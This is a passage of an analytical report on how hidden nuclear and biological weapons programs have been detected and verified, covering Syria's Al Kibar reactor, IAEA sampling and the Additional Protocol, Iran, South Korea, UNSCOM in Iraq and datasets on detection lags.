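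The photographs changed how analysts interpreted images they already had. Some showed the building before its outer shell went up, when it still resembled the reactor building at Yongbyon. Others showed the top of the reactor, with openings for fuel rods arranged as they are in North Korea. Analysts could match features in the photographs with older satellite images, which tied the interior to the building at the site. One picture showed Othman beside a man whom the Americans identified as a manager of the fuel plant at Yongbyon.

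All of this evidence passed through two governments hostile to Syria. Hayden wrote in his memoir that the Israelis had altered one photograph to remove the writing on the side of a truck. The change did not affect the other pictures of the reactor, and American analysts concluded that the set was genuine, but it gave Syria's defenders a fair reason to ask what else someone had changed. Nobody outside the intelligence services could examine the computer or its files.

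The Americans had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead. Othman's photographs covered one building and did not show where Syria planned to make the reactor's fuel or extract the plutonium.

### The strike of September 2007

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush declined and proposed exposing the reactor publicly and applying diplomatic pressure instead. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007. Assad said they had hit an unused military building. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike until March 2018, according to a report by the IAEA (2025).

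Israel and the United States did not give the IAEA their evidence until April 2008, about a year after they obtained it and seven months after the strike. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, criticized Israel for bombing first and both governments for withholding the information. With it, inspectors could have requested a special inspection in the spring of 2007, while the reactor was still standing. Syria might have refused, or stalled while workers stripped the building, but a concrete reactor hall would have been much harder to remove than Iraq's magnets. Israel judged that it could not wait, because bombing a reactor after it had started running would have spread radioactive material.

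### One visit and three refusals

Syria demolished what remained of the building within about five weeks, hauled away the debris and put up a new structure on the same spot. When IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, they could see little of the original building. They spent one day at the site, and Syria did not let them return for the rest of the 2008 to 2011 investigation.

They still found useful evidence. The pumping station could have cooled a reactor of the suspected size, and the building in satellite images had the right dimensions for one. Environmental samples contained chemically processed particles of natural uranium, which could not have come from the local soil. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The agency considered this unlikely because the particles had the wrong composition and shape for uranium munitions.

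The agency also asked to see three other places that might have been connected to the reactor. Syria refused, saying they were military sites. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers there soon after the request. This was suspicious, but the images could not show what had been in the containers.

In August 2008 a gunman killed General Suleiman at a seaside house in Syria. The next month, ElBaradei told the Board that Syria had been slow to answer questions because the agency's contact had been assassinated. Press reports identified the contact as Suleiman, who had apparently also run the secret program. His death removed one of the few people who could have explained how the parts fitted together.

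One suspected site was at Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus. NTI's *Marj as Sultan Uranium Conversion Facility* draws on a February 2011 analysis by Albright and Brannan suggesting that Syria had built a uranium conversion plant there. Two years later, newspapers discussed a possible stock of 50 tonnes of uranium metal and the removal of a large orchard nearby. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment commentary stressed how little anyone outside Syria knew, and added that Syria would certainly not have declared such a stock if it existed.

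In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not assess the other three places. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by a vote of 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council, where both hold vetoes, took no action. The agency's directors never formally called for a special inspection, and Syria's civil war soon made inspections more dangerous and the issue a lower priority for most governments.

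### Yousry Abushady's objections

Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian nuclear engineer who had worked at the IAEA and knew North Korea's gas-cooled reactors, made one of the sharpest technical challenges to this finding. He argued that the building could not have been a reactor of that type. The American journalist Gareth Porter published Abushady's case in 2017. The agency could answer parts of it in 2011, but much of the relevant physical evidence became available only in 2026.

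| Abushady's objection | Answer available by 2011 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The site had no cooling tower | Pumps could supply enough river water | Excavators uncovered cooling equipment that fits a reactor |
| It lacked most of the support buildings found at Yongbyon | Syria could have put them elsewhere | The agency identified a fuel plant and other related locations away from the reactor |
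| The building was too low | American officials said part of it was underground | Still not settled in public |
| The samples contained too little uranium and graphite | Syria had cleared the site, and Israel struck before anyone loaded fuel | Inspectors found fuel rods and a large store of graphite elsewhere |

Abushady was right that the public case in 2008 had gaps. Samples from a bombed graphite reactor ought to contain plenty of graphite, and the graphite particles the agency found were too small for analysts to determine their purity. The fuel rods explain the scarcity of uranium well, since fuel that never reached the reactor could not have contaminated it. The graphite store is weaker evidence, because it might have held spare blocks or blocks not yet installed, and a nearly finished reactor should have had a good deal of graphite in place when it was bombed.

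His broader conclusion has not held up. A program without a reactor would have had little use for tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods. He also compared the site with Yongbyon, where North Korea had built everything together and in view. Syria had spread the same functions across several sites, so each one looked incomplete by itself.

### Uranium behind the walls

In 2024, before rebels overthrew President Assad that December, Syria let inspectors take environmental samples at the three places it had refused to open for years. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained processed uranium. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reports that the particles came from one of the three places and that the new government told inspectors it had no information to explain them.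 Seventeen years after the strike, the agency had found traces at another location but still didn't know where the uranium itself was.

The answer came, perhaps not voluntarily, from Syria's new government, which told the agency about an undeclared site in a letter of 17 July 2026 and invited inspectors to come. Syria's foreign minister said his government had acted "on its own initiative", in a joint statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International (2026). But in Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026), unnamed American and Israeli officials said Israel had been watching a storage place called "Site 99" for two years, had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell, and had threatened to bomb it again. When Washington raised the matter, Syrian officials said they had not known there was nuclear material inside.

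These two accounts may not describe the same place. An American official told Axios that Site 99 held yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, along with leftovers from Al Kibar, whereas the IAEA found uranium metal at the site Syria declared. *The Nuclear Material Remaining in Syria* (2026), from the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, raises the possibility of two stockpiles. The official may also have been wrong about the material. Either way, if the account of Site 99 is accurate, Israel and the United States again knew about undeclared nuclear material for more than a year before involving the inspectors.

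Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, went to Syria with a team on 17 and 18 August. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that they saw uranium metal at a location outside Damascus and large quantities of graphite at another. Grossi later said that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and that they found boxes scattered around the site (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

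The agency sent its findings to member states in a confidential report on 1 September. Reporters from several news agencies saw it, and the European Union's delegation put much of it on the public record the following week. The main findings were:

- **The reactor.** The agency confirmed its earlier assessment of the bombed building. European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes it as a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, similar to the one at Yongbyon. Excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure that fitted this assessment, which inspectors examined in late August.
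- **The uranium.** Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, as Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reports, and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.
- **The fuel plant.** Syria had made the fuel itself and should have declared both the plant and the place where it stored the fuel.
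- **The related locations.** The three places that Assad's government had kept closed were connected to the reactor. One had been for converting uranium or making fuel, and the other two had been for temporarily storing construction materials. Syria had also planned to use one of these two for reprocessing, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026).

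The amounts fit the explanation well. The Yongbyon reactor's core holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium, so Syria had enough rods for roughly one full load, with a few tonnes to spare. The 18 tonnes of scrap and waste are the kind a fuel plant would produce. Natural uranium can't fuel a bomb as it is, but the stock came to nearly seven significant quantities.

The planned reprocessing bears on the question American analysts could not answer in 2008. A government that intended only to generate electricity or do research would have had little reason to plan for extracting plutonium from this reactor's fuel. But nothing in the published findings shows that Syria had begun to separate plutonium or design a warhead. Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian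 nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

News accounts differ on how certain the agency now is about the building. Some reported that it had confirmed the building was a reactor, while *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) says it had confirmed the building was "very likely" one. The agency's careful wording makes sense, because Israel's bombs and Syria's bulldozers had destroyed most of the reactor. But the case no longer depends on that building alone, since inspectors now have fuel, graphite and cooling equipment that all fit the same design.

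### Closing the file

On 9 September 2026 the Board adopted by consensus a resolution, proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, declaring that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. By then Syria had given the agency accounting reports for the uranium and design information for the facilities, about two decades late.

Several governments supported the resolution but noted that the work was unfinished. Britain wanted to know where the material had come from (Farrey, 2026, *UK Statement to the September 2026 IAEA Board of Governors*). That question matters beyond Syria because an unidentified supplier of uranium could have other customers. The Nordic and Baltic states (2026) said the agency was still waiting for some sampling results. They, Britain and the EU urged Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol.

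Iran used the meeting to object to how the case had begun. Its delegation's *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) argued that the agency should not base its assessments solely on information from other governments, satellite pictures and uncorroborated inferences. Iran has an interest in this argument because inspectors have relied on foreign intelligence in its own case too. The 2011 assessment also used the agency's own samples and its inspectors' observations of the pumping station. But the objection has some force. The agency turned out to be right about the reactor, but it could not prove this for 15 years, and a wrong accusation based on similar evidence would have been just as hard to clear up.

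Iran also said that a senior IAEA official had acknowledged at a briefing on 2 September that past attacks had impeded the agency's access to Syrian sites. If so, the strike left inspectors with less to examine, though Assad's government did much of the damage to the evidence and decided to keep them out.

The fate of the uranium is less settled than the Board's decision suggests. In August, American officials told Axios they hoped the material at Site 99 would be removed before the end of the year. A week later, Syria's foreign minister said the declared material would stay in Syrian custody and suggested that Syria might use it in a peaceful nuclear program, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Grossi left the choice to Syria, saying the agency only needed to know where every gram of the material was. By mid-September it was still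 in the country under IAEA oversight, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog supervises 73 tons of natural uranium in Syria* (2026).

### What stayed hidden for 19 years

Al Kibar's detection lag was about six years from the start of construction, but that figure covers only the building in Othman's photographs. The uranium, the fuel plant and the plan for reprocessing stayed unverified for another 19 years, even though the IAEA and the world's most capable intelligence services were all looking at Syria by 2008.

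A reactor needs fuel, and nobody had found any for Al Kibar, so analysts inferred that there must be a fuel plant and a stock of fuel somewhere. They suspected the right kind of place and estimated about the right quantity, but they lacked access. Exposing the reactor may have made access harder to get. Until September 2007 Syria did not know that anyone had identified its program. After that it had reason to clean up the other sites, and satellite images suggest that it started as soon as inspectors named them.

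Bombing the reactor also made the search much less urgent. Without it, Syria could not turn its fuel into plutonium, so governments that might have pressed Assad hard over a working reactor could leave the rest of the program for later. This was a reasonable judgment about the immediate danger, and the remaining sites seem to have been mostly inactive. But it left tonnes of uranium in a country that spent more than 13 years in civil war, under a government that eventually collapsed. Israeli leaders were worried enough about what remained to bomb the entrances to Site 99 in the weeks after Assad fell.

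Satellite images, particles, purchase records and the photographs had together been enough to identify one building and to suspect others. Inspectors reached the uranium only after a new government, which was under pressure from Washington and had little reason to protect Assad's secrets, told them where to look.

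## Tests of stronger inspection after 1991

Syria never adopted the Additional Protocol, so Al Kibar did not test the reforms that followed the exposure of Iraq's nuclear program in 1991. Other countries accepted these reforms, some permanently and some for a few years, and their records give a rough idea of what stronger inspection can find. UN inspectors also spent the 1990s looking for biological weapons in Iraq, with far greater powers than any treaty has granted.

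### Programme 93+2

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of its methods that was supposed to produce proposals within two years. One part of it tested environmental sampling. Enrichment and reprocessing plants leak tiny amounts of material even when run carefully, and the particles settle on floors, walls and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then picks out single particles and measures what share of their uranium is uranium-235. A particle with a 20 percent share must have come from enriched material, whatever the operator's records show.

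From September 1993 to March 1995, the IAEA collected samples in 11 countries, mostly near nuclear facilities. Its teams sampled water, sediment, soil and plants, wiped surfaces, and developed standard procedures for collecting and handling each kind of sample. Laboratories showed that they could measure extremely small traces. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by IAEA staff members Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, reports that the trials were successful and that the Board approved the method for use from 1996. Inspectors started with wipes in enrichment plants and in hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material.

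The trials showed that sampling works near a nuclear plant. Most samples came from near known facilities, so the trials could not show whether sampling would find a plant whose location is unknown. The agency has studied "wide-area" sampling, which would collect air or water across a whole region, and has tried air sampling around reprocessing operations. But the Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling only after the Board has approved it. In practice, inspectors mostly sample places they already have some reason to visit.

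### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could adopt some of the programme's proposals under its existing agreements with states. The others needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided.

A state with a protocol in force must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of listed equipment, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. At Tuwaitha, this would have let them into Building 80, where Iraq ran its first enrichment machines. The agency can also ask to take samples at places the state has not declared, but a state that says it cannot provide access may offer a neighboring location or another way to answer the agency's question.

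The agency also began to evaluate each country as a whole, where inspectors had previously drawn conclusions about one facility at a time. Analysts now compare a state's declarations with inspection results, trade data, satellite images and published research, and look for inconsistencies. If they find no sign of undeclared activity in a state with a protocol, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. This method suits the detection of a program like Syria's, whose parts each looked incomplete, but it depends on analysts noticing and following up small oddities in a growing volume of data. *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards*, by IAEA staff members Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues, describes the difficulty of keeping up with samples that grow more numerous and varied every year.

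The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and governments with something to hide have a reason to stay out. According to an IAEA handout from about 2021, 134 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force. The agency can still demand special inspections in states without one, but Robert Kelley, a former nuclear inspector, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that it has in effect forfeited this power by hardly ever using it. He counts only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary. These avoid a diplomatic crisis, but governments can decline them.

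### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003 and found a nearly finished pilot enrichment plant and a much larger one under construction. Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s. It argued that it had not yet had to report Natanz because its agreement still had the old 180-day rule for new plants.

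Inspectors then learned much that the exiles had not revealed. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges itself and had never tested them with uranium. Samples from Natanz contained highly enriched particles, which did not fit this account. Inspectors also asked to take samples at a Tehran workshop owned by a company called Kalaye Electric. Iran delayed for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In October 2003 Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium. It attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on imported parts, and the agency later found that Pakistani components supported most of this explanation.

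The second site, Fordow, is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a short letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had been watching it, and American officials said Iran had written only because it knew the site had been discovered. Inspectors visited in October and found an unfinished plant with no centrifuges. Iran said it had chosen the site in 2007, but the agency had satellite images of construction there in 2006 and earlier. Iran had announced in 2007 that it was going back to the 180-day rule, which the agency said Iran could not do on its own.

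Neither discovery is a fair test of the protocol. Iran signed it in December 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped in early 2006, before most of the work at Fordow. It applied the protocol again from 2016 to 2021. During that period Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found processed uranium, even though somebody had emptied the warehouse. Their questions about it and other undeclared locations became the second of the two long investigations of Iran described in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), and led the Board to find Iran in non-compliance in June 2025.

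In all three places, outsiders or Iran named the site, and inspectors then showed what had gone on there. Sampling has been quicker where inspectors were already present. In January 2023, after noticing that Iran had changed how its centrifuges at Fordow were connected without telling them, inspectors collected particles there enriched to 83.7 percent, far above the 60 percent Iran had declared. Iran called the higher enrichment an unintended fluctuation.

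### South Korea's confession

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made only about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10 percent and a peak of 77 percent. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The government said it had not authorized the work. The IAEA's Board of Governors expressed serious concern in November but did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

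This is probably the best evidence that the protocol can reveal activity that outsiders didn't know about. It did so because the declaration obliged the government to ask its laboratories what they had done. However, the amounts were thousands of times smaller than a significant quantity, and there was little sign of a weapons program behind them. A government that had ordered such work and meant to continue it could have left it out of the declaration.

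The case also shows that a good lead can take years to produce a finding. Samples taken at the site of the old experiment in the late 1990s contained traces of plutonium, but the agency had no explanation for them for several years.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Before the bombing of June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, but they had already lost track of part of the program. In June 2022 Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it could no longer establish how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, and would not be able to recover this knowledge. Nobody outside Iran could therefore rule out a store of spare machines for a hidden plant.

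Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began its attack that morning, and the United States joined later. By November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the strikes also targeted. The IAEA (2026) told its members that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrances to these tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not get in to check what was still there.

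Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities in late 2025, but their visits stopped again after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The table shows the situation in mid-November 2026, with uranium figures from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

| Item | What the IAEA could verify |
|---|---|
| Bushehr nuclear power plant | Inspectors visited twice in three months |
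| 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium | Neither its location nor its condition |
| 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium | Neither its location nor its condition |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Nothing; inspectors have never seen it |
| Stock of centrifuges | No reliable count since 2022 |
| Other declared facilities | No information from Iran about their status |

If all of the highly enriched uranium is at 60 percent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The detection goal for such material is one month, but the agency has been unable to check this stock for more than a year. In its report, the agency does not accuse Iran of diverting any material but says it cannot rule out diversion. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian text of the report, stressed this distinction. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security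 Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

Iran blames the bombing for the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge. Its ambassador told the Board that "this loss of continuity has a cause", according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He is right about the uranium, since inspectors knew where it was until the attack. But the attack does not explain the missing centrifuge records or Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to sites that were not bombed. At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

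The strikes may have made governments that fear an attack less willing to make declarations. Declaring a plant reveals its location to inspectors, and Iran argues that its enemies used the agency's work as legal cover for bombing. In November 2026 the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had to promise again that his staff would protect confidential information.

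### Iraq's missing growth media

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began looking for germ weapons in Iraq in August 1991. It had the same powers as the nuclear inspectors who caught the convoy of magnets that June, but much less information. Western intelligence had correctly suspected one of Iraq's research sites, Salman Pak. It had missed Al Hakam, an isolated desert plant that Iraq built in 1988 to produce germ weapons, and the plant came through the war undamaged. Bombs did destroy a baby milk factory that had no part in the program.

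Smithson recounts that Iraq prepared for inspectors by secretly destroying its germ weapons in 1991, scrubbing the buildings, and converting its Al Hakam plant to making animal feed protein and pesticide. Scientists had to sign a paper accepting execution if they revealed what they had done. Iraq admitted only to some research and gave the inspectors 75 ampoules of seed cultures.

American U-2 planes photographed Iraqi sites for UNSCOM. At first the American analysts objected when the inspectors' findings contradicted their reading of the pictures. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the commission, arranged for both groups to look at the images together, and the analysts' interpretations improved once inspectors who had been inside the buildings explained what was in them.

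The decisive clue was Iraq's import of about 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, in the late 1980s. The official buyer was the Ministry of Health, but Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Hospitals would also normally buy media in small packs because it spoils after opening, and much of this came in large drums. Inspectors compared suppliers' records with the stocks they could find and could not trace about 17 tons. Iraq said that it had sent the media to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it in 1991.

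The inspectors did not accept this and reported the gap to the Security Council. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them only after Hussein Kamel left the country in August. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

### Smithson's claim that inspections can work

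Smithson argues that UNSCOM disproved the belief, held by many governments, that a ban on germ weapons cannot be verified. The order of events supports her, because Iraq admitted to production a month before Kamel defected. The inspectors had already uncovered it through purchase records, visits and interviews, without a defector of Pasechnik's rank. The program was also small, with about 500 people compared with the Soviet Union's estimated 65,000, so its size alone had not revealed it.

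Smithson's evidence comes largely from interviews with dozens of the inspectors, and UNSCOM's success depended on conditions that a treaty would struggle to reproduce. Besides its unusual powers, UNSCOM had the leverage of sanctions that would continue until the inspectors were satisfied. Even so, Iraq's admission took four years. Al Hakam stayed open for most of that time, and by her account its pesticide work taught the staff techniques they could have used for anthrax.

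The clue also depended on imports. After Iraq had trouble buying growth media in 1990, its scientists learned to make their own from local ingredients. Had they done this a few years earlier, inspectors would have had no foreign sales records to compare with hospital use. The Soviet program, which bought little abroad, would have left few such records.

The inspections in Iraq therefore disprove the skeptics' strongest claim, that inspectors can never tell a weapons plant from a civilian one. They do not show that inspectors could do so with only the powers most governments would accept. The skeptics have a better case about weaker inspections. The fairest test of that case would be a permanent inspectorate working under the convention, which has never existed.

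Events after inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 also strengthen Smithson's case. By 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's germ weapons program was active and larger than before the 1991 war. Their claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories relied heavily on a single defector, code-named Curveball. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found neither the laboratories nor an active program. Intelligence agencies working without inspectors had also been wrong before 1991, when they missed Al Hakam.

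### What cooperation changed

Kelley took part in nuclear weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and his study compares them.

| Country | Why the inspectors came | How the government behaved | What the inspectors could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, from 1993 | The government invited them after announcing its past program | Cooperative | The history of the nuclear material in detail, and the dismantling of the weapons with more difficulty, because South Africa had destroyed most of the records |
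| Iraq, from 1991 | The Security Council imposed inspections after a war | Hostile until shortly before the 2003 invasion | The extent of the old program, after years of work by large teams |
| Libya, from late 2003 | The government gave up its program and the IAEA acted on American and British information | Cooperative | The centrifuge and uranium work, and the weapon plans, which two specialists from nuclear weapons states examined |

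A few people settled the weapons question in South Africa, while Iraq required a quasi-military operation. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of cooperation, because South Africa and Libya had already decided to stop and had much less reason to hide things. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee full disclosure, since Libya still gave a false date for its first dealings with Khan.

Iraq is a better comparison because its behavior changed while the agency's inspectors stayed much the same. In 2003 it cooperated extensively, hoping to delay an invasion, and Kelley says the inspectors were able to document thoroughly that it had no nuclear program. This was partly because Iraq cooperated and partly because inspectors who had spent years reconstructing the old program knew what to look for. The invasion went ahead anyway, and one of Kelley's lessons is that other governments may not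 accept that a country has disarmed, however good the evidence.

He also concludes that inspectors rarely recover a right once they have given it up, and he warns against destroying evidence before anyone has analyzed it. South Africa destroyed its records before the inspectors came, which limited what its government could prove even though it was willing to cooperate.

### Why the germ weapons ban still has no inspectors

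Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to study verification in 1991. A group of government experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite monitoring to interviews and sampling. The group concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could make compliance easier to judge.

Governments including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also held trial inspections at vaccine plants and similar facilities. They generally reported that inspectors could learn a good deal by touring a plant, talking to its staff and checking its records, and that the hosts could still protect commercial secrets. Like the IAEA's sampling trials, these visits took place at sites whose owners had agreed to them and were not trying to deceive anyone. The visits were therefore good evidence about whether hosts could protect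 trade secrets, but much weaker evidence about whether inspectors could catch cheating.

Negotiators worked on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefense work and commercial secrets. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the convention's review conference adjourned without a result.

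Both sides had evidence for their positions. The draft's visits would have been much weaker than UNSCOM's, and officials who doubted that such visits would expose another Biopreparat were probably right. But rejecting the draft left the convention without routine visits, and its members did not negotiate on verification again for two decades.

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but it has until the next review conference, due by 2027 at the latest. It decides by consensus, so any one government can block a measure. When Smithson's study appeared in November 2025, the members had still not agreed to add inspections.

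President Trump made a different proposal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, saying that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it. Software that compares trade records with a country's medical needs might flag something like Iraq's growth media purchases sooner than people did. But Iraq had an explanation for every purchase, and inspectors had to be inside the country to show that the explanations were false. Smithson thinks that an AI system could be useful, but that the convention would still need inspections to provide concrete evidence and dismantle whatever they found.

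## How often and how fast hidden programs are found

Inspectors in Syria and Iran mostly confirmed hidden sites that others had already pointed to, so a lot depends on how soon anyone notices one. The table gives dates for the four programs. The detection lag ends at discovery, which in each case came before full confirmation.

| Program | Start | First outside suspicion | Confirmation | Detection lag | What broke the secret |
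|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1971, secret decree | By early 1980 | 1992, Yeltsin's admission | 18 years, to 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik's defection |
| Iraqi enrichment | Late 1981, formal decision | Late 1970s, about a bomb in general | July 1991, Iraq's declaration | More than 9 years, to June 1991 | A defector's account and inspectors' photographs of a convoy |
| Khan network | 1987, first known sale | Early 1990s | December 2003, Libya's announcement | About 13 years, to 2000 | American and British intelligence, later backed by a seized cargo |
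| Al Kibar | 2001, construction | By 2006 | 2011, IAEA finding; 2026, fuel found | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs copied from a Syrian official's computer |

Every start date is debatable, so the lags could easily be wrong by two to four years. Counting from the 1973 decree that created Biopreparat shortens its lag by two years. Iraq had done related work in the 1970s, before its formal decision, and Khan first offered centrifuges to Libya in 1984. American officials thought Syria and North Korea might have begun cooperating as early as 1997, which would lengthen Al Kibar's lag to ten years, the same as Iraq's.

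In three of the four cases, outsiders had suspicions well before they discovered the program. They suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb before it had decided to enrich uranium, but they did not know which buildings or machines to look for.

### The wider record of secret plants

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) provides a larger sample, listing the enrichment and reprocessing plants on which construction began between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann and Tkach started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, searched trade journals, IAEA lists and other sources, and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. The version of the data described in Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* has 253 plants.

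Fuhrmann and Tkach marked a plant as covert if the outside world did not know of it when work began. Of the 31 countries, 21 (68 percent) had built at least one covert plant, and all 21 arguably had weapons programs. Starting in secret was therefore normal for a government that wanted a bomb. But the figure is weak evidence about treaty violations, because many of these countries had no treaty commitment to violate. The coding also covers only whether a plant began in secret, not how long it stayed secret.

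The dataset could also miss plants that were never discovered. Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded a country as never having pursued such plants if at least five sources said so, and 38 of the 69 countries fell into this group. A country that kept its plants perfectly hidden would have been put in the same group. They acknowledge that they may have missed some plants, but argue that these are probably recent and in countries that people already suspect. That is plausible, but the argument relies on the same public sources.

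A 2005 National Academies review judged the American record good, finding that in every known case US intelligence learned of a nuclear weapons effort fairly early and well before the country had a device. The individual cases are more mixed. Analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but thought it would not operate for another three years. India's 1974 test surprised them, and the tip about a South African test site in 1977 came from the Soviet Union. The Academies credit the United States with photographing Israel's Dimona site in the late 1950s. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, however, the CIA missed Dimona, and its peers did worse. As with Al Kibar, analysts had photographs of the building without knowing what it was.

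The Academies also say that the United States identified and destroyed key Iraqi facilities in 1991, although the planners who bombed Tarmiya did not know what it was for. They concluded that a secret nuclear weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection". When they published this, Syria had been building its reactor at Al Kibar for about four years, and nobody outside had recognized it. Their conclusion assumed an agreement that let inspectors visit suspicious sites, and Syria did not allow such visits. Al Kibar still fits their broader claim, because outsiders found the reactor before it had made any plutonium.

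### Misses and false alarms

Researchers have compared intelligence agencies' assessments of foreign nuclear programs with what those programs turned out to be, and their results conflict.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference version of a study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount later published, covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right, mainly for reasons connected with policy. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* found that most forecasts, especially those by independent experts, also overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread to more countries.

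Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from declassified American, British and German files. He reported in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. After 1960, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which draws on close to 200 American assessments of other countries' intentions from 1957 to 1966, gives a figure in between. Nearly 80 percent of the assessments that could be checked against later events were correct, and accuracy improved sharply in the 1960s.

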